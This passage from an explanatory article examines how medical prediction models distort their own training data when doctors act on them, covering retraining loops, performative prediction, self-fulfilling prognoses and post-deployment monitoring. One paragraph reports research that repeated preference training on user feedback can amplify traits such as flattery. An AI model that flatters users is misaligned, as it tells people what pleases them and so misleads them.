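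The second task, based on a data set called imSitu, was to label the activity and gender of people in photographs. For activities where about 70% of the labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male.

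In the third task, a small language model completed sentences, and the average number of quotation marks per completion served as a rough measure of repetitive writing. When the model searched for the most probable text, this average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, exceeding the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and later models could exaggerate more. When the model sampled its words at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

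The formula is hard to apply to a hospital because the human-labelled cases must be a fair sample of all cases. Overrides rarely are, as the earlier drug alert examples showed. So if doctors follow 90% of predictions, it would be wrong to put the remaining 10% into the formula and conclude that the bias can grow at most tenfold.

### Whether the error eventually settles

More recent work gives a less alarming picture of repeated retraining, though under assumptions that the palliative-care example breaks. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on a "stable signal", which the model cannot affect, and partly on the model's own prediction. In the simplest case,

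expected outcome = α × signal + β × prediction.

Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch two videos. On quality alone, they would watch the first for 10 minutes and the second for 20. The platform displays videos with higher predictions more prominently, which adds half a minute of viewing for each predicted minute. Here α is 1 and β is 0.5. If the first model predicts 10 and 20 minutes, people will watch for 15 and 30, and the next model will predict those figures. With repeated retraining, the predictions converge to 20 and 40 minutes, twice what quality alone would produce, but the second video still ranks higher.

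If β is 1 or more, the predictions in this example grow without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions, called regularisation, can prevent this however strong the model's influence is. Rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after each round also prevents it. With either method, the ranking of the predictions converges to that of the stable signal, but their absolute values may be wrong.

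This is less helpful if the model influences some cases more than others. Suppose the first video gains 0.8 minutes for each predicted minute and the second still gains 0.5. The predictions now settle at 50 and 40 minutes, and the worse video ranks first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the result then may not follow the stable signal. In a hospital with a threshold, the model strongly affects the patients it flags and has little effect on the rest. With full trust, every flagged patient dies, so their records contain no stable signal.

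Hardt also examines language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the initial error shrinks by 10% per round, leaving about a tenth of it after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all old data and a tenth of each addition is real, the error shrinks far more slowly. In the long run, ten times as many rounds remove only about a fifth of the remaining error. The advice to keep old data suits the hospital simulation, where the original data were correct and the later data were wrong. Here the original model is wrong and correct data keep arriving, so keeping everything slows the correction. A developer should keep the data that the model did not influence, whatever their age.

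Hardt assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly, so δ is zero in Taori and Hashimoto's terms. Experiments suggest that this is sometimes nearly true. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeatedly training language models on their own outputs mostly did not strengthen their existing traits. The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some responses over others. It could strengthen traits when each round started from the previous round's model, but not when each round restarted from the original. According to the paper, a company could easily amplify a trait by repeatedly training on user feedback that rewards it, as OpenAI may have done with flattery.

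Medical records written by AI seem to be more vulnerable. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes experiments with more than 800,000 synthetic items, including clinical notes and images. As models learned from earlier models' output without human checks, their rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%, while their reports remained confident. After two generations, physicians who did not know the source of the documents judged them clinically useless. These models increasingly missed dangerous illness, whereas the palliative-care model predicts too many deaths. In both cases, patients who would contradict the model disappear from the training data.

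An error that stops growing can still be large. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that in the recommendation platform simulated by Pagan and colleagues, the error took about 10,000 time steps to settle and then remained indefinitely.

### Evidence from cardiac arrest patients

Doctors' own predictions can also be self-confirming, and research on cardiac arrest suggests how often this happens. Many patients remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and doctors often withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, when more aggressive care might have changed the outcome. The researchers asked 38 experts to estimate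 each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more for 63.8% of these patients, and every expert who reviewed the case did so for 15.9%. A model that treats all these deaths as inevitable would therefore learn from some doubtful labels. But only 14.2% of the patients had an estimate of 10% or more from any expert, and the median estimate was below 1%. The share of recorded deaths that were avoidable is therefore unlikely to be anywhere near the 64% in the simulated batch with full trust.

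However, the experts may have been too pessimistic. They knew the patients had died, and they had trained in a field where doctors withdraw life support from patients with poor signs. Elmer and colleagues raise the same concern about published research.

A better test is to follow patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose after three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome and 68 had died or were severely disabled.

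Single warning signs sometimes predicted the wrong outcome. In the first week, 24 of the 83 patients tested had no pupil or corneal reflexes, and five of those 24 later did well. If doctors had withdrawn support from everyone with this sign, all 24 would probably have died, and a model trained on the records would have learned that the sign always predicts a bad outcome. By two weeks, only one of the 33 patients who did well had the sign.

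Combinations of signs were more reliable. Nobody with two or more unfavourable results within two weeks had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew support early. These patients' test results were similar to, or worse than, those of patients who did badly, which suggests that self-fulfilling predictions are not the main reason the tests appear to work. But with only 33 good outcomes, the true false-positive rate could still be about 9%, even though the study found no false positives.

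## Estimating the effect of retraining when acting on the advice prevents the predicted outcome

Most medical alerts are meant to prevent the event they predict. When one succeeds, as on the hypothetical ward A, the next model learns that such patients are safe. The next model can therefore get worse even when the prediction is right, the doctor responds well and the patient benefits, whereas in the palliative-care simulations the damage came from wrong predictions that doctors believed.

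The size of the first error is easy to estimate. Suppose *r* is the risk without the alert, *f* is the follow probability among flagged patients, and *e* is the share of events that following the alert prevents. Then

recorded risk = *r* × (1 − *f* × *e*).

For ward A, *r* is 40%, *f* is 1 and *e* is 0.75, which gives a recorded risk of 10%. If doctors had treated only half of the patients, chosen at random, the recorded risk would have been 25%. The value of *e* has to come from outside the records, for example from a clinical trial.

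### Vaccines and risky drugs

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with influenza. Before anyone has been vaccinated, assessors judge influenza to be a serious danger, which prompts widespread vaccination. A later assessment shows a much lower risk, and a careless reader might conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

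Most people would avoid that mistake because they remember the vaccination campaign. The mistake is easier to miss in the second example, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, like the one Scotland's health service uses. The score shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it. Each January, the health service calculates scores from patients' current records, and in December it trains a new model on those January records and the admissions that followed. The new model therefore treats many patients as still taking the drug after they had stopped.

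Suppose the risk of admission is 30% for people who stay on the drug and 10% for everyone else, including those who stop. Doctors take 80% of users off the drug. Of the patients listed in January as taking it, 14% are later admitted (20% of 30% plus 80% of 10%). The new model therefore estimates that the drug adds four percentage points to the risk, when it adds 20. Doctors who rely on that estimate will have less reason to stop prescribing the drug.

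Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe how two existing scores could underestimate risk if they were refitted after doctors had acted on them. QRISK3 estimates cardiovascular risk, and a high score may lead a doctor to prescribe blood pressure drugs. A model refitted on the resulting records would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. The ASPRE score estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can use it to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk but has slight dangers of its own. A model refitted on women who took aspirin because of their scores could badly underestimate the risk for similar women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that the original ASPRE data may already contain a little of this bias, since doctors may have given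 aspirin to women they were worried about.

### How each score depends on the last

Liley and colleagues turn these examples into a formula. A patient has some features that nobody can change, *s*, such as age, and others that a doctor can change, *a*, such as medication. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the patient's risk after any intervention, and let *g*(ρ, *a*) be what *a* becomes once the doctor has responded to a score of ρ. (Their full version also includes features missing from the records, and averages over them.)

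Before any score exists, the first model learns the risk under ordinary care, ρ₀ = *R*(*s*, *a*). Doctors who see ρ₀ then change *a* to *g*(ρ₀, *a*), but the training data still pair the outcome with the original *a*. The second model therefore learns ρ₁ = *R*(*s*, *g*(ρ₀, *a*)). For patients with the same *s* and *a*, only the previous score differs from one round to the next, so

ρₙ₊₁ = *R*(*s*, *g*(ρₙ, *a*)) = *h*(ρₙ).

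A higher score leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk, so *h* falls as ρ rises. Scores therefore alternate between high and low from one round to the next.

The formula assumes that each round has new patients, that the developer trains only on the latest round, that the model fits those data perfectly, and that nothing else changes. The last two assumptions don't hold in practice, but they show that the problem occurs even without poor modelling.

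Two cases show what can happen. In both, a certain kind of patient has an untreated risk of 0.6. In the first case, doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, and treatment cuts the risk by 80% of the score. A score of 0.5, for example, cuts the risk by 40%. The recursion is

ρₙ₊₁ = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ρₙ) = 0.6 − 0.48ρₙ.

In the second case, doctors treat every patient who scores at least 0.5 and nobody else, and treatment lowers the risk to 0.2.

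| Model version | Score if treatment rises with the score | Score if doctors treat everyone at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Fifth | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Long run | 0.41 | Alternates between 0.60 and 0.20 |

The scores in the first case settle at the value that *h* leaves unchanged. Solving ρ = 0.6 − 0.48ρ gives 0.6/1.48, or about 0.41. This is the risk of a patient who receives the treatment that a score of 0.41 prompts. It would equal the untreated risk only if that score prompted no effective treatment.

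In the second case, the score of 0.2 is the risk with treatment. The score of 0.6 is the risk without treatment, but the hospital relearns it only by leaving a whole round of patients untreated. Once doctors act on that score, the next version of the model gives 0.2 again.

Both hospitals would have had fewer events among their patients if they had kept the first model. Where treatment rises with the score, the first model's score of 0.6 leads to 312 events per 1,000 patients, compared with 405 once retraining has settled. Where treatment depends on a cut-off, the first model leads to 200 events per 1,000 in every round, while retraining alternates between 200 and 600, an average of 400.

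In the first case, an ordinary calibration check would make the wrong model look better. The first version predicts a risk of 60% and the hospital observes 31%, so it appears to overstate the risk almost twofold. The settled version predicts 41% and the hospital observes 41%.

### When scores settle and when they alternate

Liley and colleagues prove that, if *h* is smooth, only these two long-run results are possible. Applying a falling function twice gives a rising one, so the odd-numbered scores never reverse direction, and neither do the even-numbered ones. Scores must stay between 0 and 1, so each sequence approaches a limit. If the two limits are the same, the scores settle. Otherwise, they alternate.

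Whether the scores settle or alternate depends on how steeply *h* falls. They settle if raising the score by one percentage point lowers the resulting risk by less than one point throughout the range in which the scores move. In the first worked case, it lowers the risk by 0.48 points, so each score is about half as far from the settling point as the one before. If the slope at the settling point is −1 or steeper, the scores alternate unless the first score is exactly at that point. If the slope is shallower than −1 there but steeper elsewhere, whether the scores settle can depend on the first score.

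Scores can alternate even without a cut-off. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, a small change in a patient's condition greatly changes the risk. The untreated risk is 50%, and treatment increases smoothly with the score. Applying their formula repeatedly eventually makes the scores alternate between about 33% and 9%. In another example, the scores settle for some kinds of patients and alternate for others, even though all the patients have the same doctors and model. A hospital that tracks only its average score could easily miss this.

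A cut-off makes the scores more likely to alternate between versions because treatment changes abruptly at that point. The alternation can start when doctors follow the advice more often. In the second worked case, suppose doctors treat a random 20% of the patients who score at least 0.5. The recorded risk is then 0.52, which is still above the cut-off, so the score stays at 0.52. If they treat half, the recorded risk is 0.4, the next version flags nobody, and the scores alternate between 0.6 and 0.4. In this example, alternation begins when doctors treat more than a quarter of the flagged patients.

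When scores change smoothly and nothing else does, three successive versions are enough to recover the untreated risk. This follows from a result by Hardt, whose formula for retraining covers the first worked case if the model's influence, β, is −0.48. The score changed by −0.288 and then by +0.138. Dividing the second change by the first gives β, and the untreated risk is

second score − β × first score = 0.312 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.6.

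The method requires the patients' underlying risk to stay the same, even if the scores have not settled, and this is often not true when a hospital has decided to retrain. If the untreated risk fell from 0.6 to 0.5 before the third version, the third score would be about 0.375, and the same calculation would give 0.44, lower than both the old risk and the new one. Hardt shows that successive changes no longer isolate β when the environment also changes, unless the analyst knows something about how it changes.

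### Performative prediction and stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of performative predictions, which influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In its notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when an organisation uses that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D*(θ) is the same for every model.

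Let *L*(θ, *D*) be a model's average error on the data *D*. A model θ is performatively stable if

*L*(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ *L*(θ′, *D*(θ)) for every other model θ′.

In other words, no other model fits the data that this one produces any better, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if

*L*(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ *L*(θ′, *D*(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

This compares each model on the data that it would itself produce, which an organisation can't do by looking at one set of records.

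Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how much the data change when the parameters change, β limits how quickly the slope of the error measure can change, and γ is the error measure's minimum curvature. This β is not the same as Hardt's. For squared error in the first worked case, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.48, so εβ/γ is also 0.48. This meets the condition and gives the same rate of convergence as before.

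The condition cannot hold with a sharp cut-off, because a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give an example much like the second worked case, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such jumps are common in medicine and education. They cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Students' actual likelihood of graduating jumps at that cut-off. Even without a cut-off, finding a stable model can be extremely hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the model's influence is slightly too strong for the convergence theorem, the problem is in general as hard as finding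 a Nash equilibrium in a game, for which nobody expects an efficient method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the organisation choose at random among several models. Their theorem applies to any training method whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the organisation picks at random from the versions such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions. For squared error, retraining on all the data collected so far is one such method.

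In the second worked case, pooling the data steadies the scores, but more patients come to harm. Suppose every round has the same number of patients and the hospital trains each new model on all patients so far. The scores begin at 0.6, 0.4, 0.47 and 0.5, then stay close to 0.5. Doctors treat patients only when the score reaches the cut-off, which eventually happens in one round out of four. The average risk is therefore 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 when the scores alternated and 0.2 under the original model.

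### Why a stable model need not be good

Stability guarantees only that a model predicts well in the conditions it has created. Another model might create conditions in which prediction is easier. In the first worked case, the stable score is 0.41, while a score of 0.43 gives the lowest squared error after allowing for the score's own effect on patients. The two are close because the score's influence on patients is fairly weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are always close when the model has little influence and the error measure is suitably curved.

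When predictions strongly influence outcomes, a model that retraining leaves unchanged can be uninformative even though another model would be right every time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a developer can always find predictions that are both calibrated and stable, but that these may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if each student's chance of passing became whatever a model predicted, a model that predicted 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated and retraining would not change it, but it would not distinguish students who pass from those who fail. A model that predicted 100% for everyone would be right every time, because every student would then pass.

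Accuracy is also the wrong goal if a hospital wants to prevent the event. In the first worked case, a score of 1 would be a terrible prediction, but it would produce the most treatment and reduce the risk to 0.12. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a similar example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If treatment is proportional to the score, the score might settle at 30%. The patient then receives milder treatment than a 50% risk would justify, and the risk stays at 30% even if full treatment is cheap.

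Treatment usually has costs, so giving every patient a score of 1 would be undesirable. Liley and colleagues therefore ask whether the settled scores lead to good use of a limited budget. In their counterexample, half the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and the other half 73%. The scores settle at 23% and 63%, and the average risk after treatment is 42.8%. Spending the same budget entirely on the high-risk patients would reduce the average to 42.3%. The gain is small, but it shows that retraining can converge without finding the best use of treatment.

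Retraining can also make a better modelling method look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first model that gave every patient one of two scores, followed by a logistic regression of the correct form. Without interventions, the average gap between predicted and true risk was 0.124 for the crude model and 0.056 for the regression. When doctors acted on the crude model's scores before the developers trained the regression, the regression's error rose to 0.197. Someone comparing 0.197 with the crude model's original 0.124 would wrongly keep the crude method. Liley and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods by fitting both to the same round of data.

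### Retraining in simulated intensive care

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest simulation of this problem, which used about 130,000 intensive-care admissions to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The University of Michigan helped conduct the study, which was published as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023).

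The simulation has two settings for how much a model is used. The intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that lead staff to change a patient's care. The effective intervention rate is the share that lead to a change in care that prevents the event. It equals *f* × *e* in the formula above, applied to patients who would otherwise have had the event. If staff act on half of the correct warnings and the change prevents the event in a tenth of those cases, the effective rate is 5%. Vaid and colleagues tried rates from 0% to 75%. When a warning prevented a death, they changed the patient's label from "died" to "survived".

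In the first scenario, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, simulated its use in the next period and retrained it. After each update, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died. They then measured specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag.

With an effective rate of only 5%, one round of retraining reduced specificity from 44% to 27% and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The drop in specificity raised the number of false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Averaged over all updates, specificity was 60% without intervention, 48% at an effective rate of 5% and 41% at 50%. Most of the decline came in the first one or two updates. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as Liley and colleagues' formula would predict.

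In the published version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one round of retraining. These are relative losses, so the fall from 44% to 27%, a drop of 17 percentage points, counts as 39%.

Preventing one death in 20 does a surprising amount of harm, and another assumption may explain much of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model classified as safe, so that 1% of those who would have survived died instead. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would die without the model, and the original model flags 90 of them. It correctly classifies 396 survivors as safe, but about four of them now die from neglect. An effective rate of 5% prevents four or five deaths among the flagged patients. To flag 90% of the recorded deaths again, the developer must lower the threshold far enough to include some of the neglected patients, who had looked healthy.

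If the missed deaths are spread evenly among the patients the model cleared, and its ranking stays the same, this reduces specificity from 44% to about 31%. Without the neglect, specificity falls only to about 42%. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harms models even with no neglect, so their basic finding doesn't depend on assuming it. But to predict what preventing a few deaths would do to its own model, a hospital should run the simulation on its own records, with and without neglect, rather than use their headline figures.

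### How one model spoils another's labels

This problem can affect a model before anyone has used it. In the second scenario, a Mount Sinai hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. Developers later train a second model to predict death. When clinicians act on the first model's warnings and prevent an injury, they may also prevent the death that would have followed, and the second model then learns to associate that patient's warning signs with survival.

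The training data for the second model contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The kidney model changed 18 of these deaths into survivals at an effective rate of 5%, and 185, about 17% of all deaths, at 50%. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58% at the lower rate and to 54% at the higher one. The AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst.

These losses are smaller than in the first scenario, but several models can add to them. Models that warn of sepsis and pneumonia would also prevent deaths, and each would alter the labels used to train any later mortality model. The developers of that later model might not know about the sepsis and pneumonia models, or might look only for records influenced by an earlier mortality model and find none.

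Vaid and colleagues argue that a model that diagnoses an existing condition cannot spoil its own labels in this way, because treating a condition, such as a broken bone, doesn't change whether the patient had it when the diagnosis was made. But such a model can still affect other models that learn from the same records. If it helps staff treat the sickest patients first, the link between severe illness and death in those records weakens.

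In the third scenario, the hospital used the kidney and mortality models at the same time. Once staff acted on one prediction, the patient's condition could change enough to make the other out of date. Of 23,053 predictions, 118 for kidney injury and 141 for death became invalid when staff acted on 10% of the correct warnings, rising to 5,841 and 6,962 when they acted on 75%. Vaid and colleagues counted invalid predictions as wrong, which reduced the kidney model's accuracy from 45% to 33% and the mortality model's from 49% to 35%. The remedy is to recalculate every score after a change in treatment, though this may require new blood tests and other measurements.

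The published paper found no updating method that worked in every setting. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers advised developers to simulate planned updates at each hospital before using a model there, and to record how and when predictions influence care. Because one model can alter another's labels, those records need to cover every model that affected a patient's care, including those that predict other outcomes.

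## Testing whether the records have been affected

The usual performance figures can mislead an organisation checking its model for a feedback loop. A model can keep its accuracy while harming people, or appear to fail while helping them. False positives can also rise while the AUC stays the same.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop receiving radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation,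 so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit and refuses those who would.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 60 and 20 survive. The new policy therefore causes 20 more patients to die within six months. But the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the model was doing better in practice than in development. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is correct only if they don't get radiotherapy.

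The opposite can happen with an alert. Suppose 100 high-risk patients have a 40% chance of going into shock, another 100 have a 10% chance, and nobody receives preventive treatment. A model that flags the high-risk group has an AUC of 0.70. If doctors then treat the flagged patients and reduce their risk to 10%, the alert has prevented 30 cases of shock, but its AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance.

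Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two kinds of patient. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if that change widens the gap between the groups and falls if it narrows the gap.

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises, the model | If the AUC falls, the model |
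|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Did harm | Helped |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Helped | Did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Helped | Did harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Did harm | Helped |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the shock alert in the last. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually large treatment effects. Models could be highly accurate on historical data, including data from other hospitals, and still be harmful. They point out that US and European medicines regulators recommend monitoring models after deployment but focus on predictive performance, and that kind of monitoring would not detect the problem with the radiotherapy policy.

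### How far these results apply

The table is less reliable when there are three kinds of patient. Suppose three groups of 100 untreated patients have risks of 10%, 30% and 50%. Doctors then start treating everyone with a risk of 30% or more. The treatment reduces the middle group's risk to 10% but does nothing for the sickest patients, whose illness is too advanced. It prevents 20 events and harms nobody, yet the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.75, because the middle group now has the same risk as the healthiest group and the sickest patients are easier to distinguish from the rest. The last row of the table would wrongly class this model as harmful.

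Real models usually give many different scores, and doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before they had a model. A change in the mix of patients can also move the AUC without any change in treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they recommend the table only for judging a model after a hospital has adopted it without a proper evaluation. More generally, interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing how treatment changed.

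Checking calibration would have exposed the radiotherapy policy, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated on historical data and stays so once doctors use it, then for every kind of patient either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If a hospital finds that its model's calibration has held up, the model may therefore have made no difference.

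That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. On the hypothetical ward B, 100 patients received drugs that did nothing for them. If doctors stopped giving those drugs because of a model's predictions, the rate of shock would stay at 10% and the model would remain calibrated, but 100 people would avoid a useless treatment. The cancer centre likewise wanted to reduce overtreatment.

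The proof also requires each score to belong to one kind of patient. If two kinds share a score of 40%, treatment might lower the risk to 20% for one and raise it to 60% for the other. The average would still be 40%, and the calibration check would miss both the benefit and the harm.

Good calibration also does not rule out a problem with a model that a hospital has already retrained on affected records. As in the earlier example of repeated retraining, the model's predictions may match the records only because the latest version leads to the same care as the previous one.

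### Useful models that appear to fail

Many hospitals never check how a model performs after deployment. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of sepsis models in use, found that about two thirds of the studies done after implementation did not report the model's performance in practice. Of the three that did, one found an improvement and two found marked declines. Those declines could mean that the models were bad, or that doctors acted on the alerts and prevented sepsis.

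Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large the second effect could be. They altered the test data for a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. If the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they changed the record to show one, with a chosen probability. If that patient had deteriorated, they then changed the outcome to "no deterioration", with another chosen probability.

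The model and its predictions stayed the same, but as both probabilities approached 100%, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that the patients who deteriorated tended to have lower scores than those who didn't. The simulated doctors had rescued the patients with high scores, so many of the remaining events were among patients whom the model had missed. A hospital that saw such a figure might withdraw a model that was saving lives, or retrain it on the altered outcomes.

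Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how the model would have performed if nobody had acted on it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and the model flags 100 of them. Without the model, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of these 40 flagged patients from deteriorating.

| Measure | Without any response to alerts | In the hospital's records |
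|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate (positive predictive value) | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags (sensitivity) | 67% | 33% |

To recover the first column, the hospital needs to know how many events the model prevented. It can estimate this from the change in treatment:

change in the event rate = (treatment effect after deployment × share treated after) − (treatment effect before × share treated before).

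If doctors treated 5% of patients before deployment and 15% afterwards, and each treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, the change is −0.30 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 = −0.03, or 30 fewer events per 1,000 patients. The corrected predictive value is then

recorded predictive value − change in the event rate / share of patients flagged = 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40.

Adding the 30 prevented events to the 30 recorded ones also corrects the sensitivity, to 67%, because the model flagged 40 of those 60 patients. The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

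In simulations with a million patients, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% too low and the uncorrected predictive value about 65% too low. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. The correction would be harder for a real hospital, which has to estimate the effect of treatment from patients whom doctors chose to treat. In the example above, estimating the effect at 20 points instead of 30 would give a predictive value of 30% instead of 40%.

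The error shrinks if the model changes who receives treatment without changing how many people do. For example, an alert can't increase admissions to an intensive care unit that is always full. If the number of people treated stays the same, an error in the estimated effect would cancel out as long as it was equal before and after deployment.

The correction also assumes that a low score never changes anyone's care. That assumption is wrong if staff pay less attention to patients whom the model classifies as safe, as Vaid and colleagues assumed in their simulation. The correction applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would need further work before it could be used with the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient repeatedly.

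### Six ways to monitor one model

It may be enough for a hospital to learn quickly when something goes wrong with a model, without knowing exactly how well it performs. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to detect such problems in a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the score, a clinician decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. The model predicts the risk separately with and without the appointment, so the hospital can compare each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received.

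They considered three standards that the model might have to meet:

- Its positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average.
- They are right often enough in each of several chosen groups of patients.
- Its predicted risks are not overconfident in any group. A prediction of 80% is overconfident if the true risk is 60%, and so is a prediction of 20% if the true risk is 40%.

Feng and colleagues tested each standard with data from ordinary care, in which clinicians chose who received a follow-up, and with data in which chance partly determined who received one, which gave six procedures. A seventh, naive procedure compared the average predictions with the recorded outcomes and ignored the model's effect on care. Each procedure added up the evidence against the model as patients arrived and raised an alarm when the total crossed a limit. They set the limits for the first six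 procedures to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. They then simulated a sudden rise in risk after the 500th patient in 12 settings.

The naive procedure raised an alarm fastest when the risk rose for all patients, but partly for the wrong reason, since its measure of the model had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the predictions. In other settings it was among the slowest.

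Among the other procedures, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the problem. Its advantage tended to be greater when the rise in risk was small or affected fewer patients. Randomised data sped up detection when the risk rose among patients with a follow-up, who were scarce in ordinary care, but slowed it when the risk rose among patients without one. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence check.

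Feng and colleagues therefore consider the overconfidence check on ordinary data reasonable for this model. But an alarm is hard to interpret, because a small group whose predictions were never accurate can set it off. The check also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome.

A simpler approach is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the alert did not change their outcomes. But most of them had low scores, so they don't represent all patients. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach can still work if the hospital compares untreated patients who have the same score. This requires either that treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts, or that unrecorded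 factors distort the comparison by the same amount throughout the monitoring period. Both conditions fail if doctors become better at spotting which high-scoring patients are safe.

Even when valid, the method is slow if doctors trust the model. If they treat 99% of patients with high scores, the hospital needs 10,000 such patients to see 100 untreated ones. In a simulation where the model had become least accurate for high-risk patients, greater trust delayed detection. One common remedy, which gives extra weight to the rare untreated patients, never detected the problem when trust was high. So hospitals whose records a model has affected most are also likely to find it hardest to notice when the model fails.

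Feng and colleagues also tried their method on records of nausea after surgery in San Francisco. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were. The alarm was probably correct, but the method could not identify the cause.

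### Testing the model's influence directly

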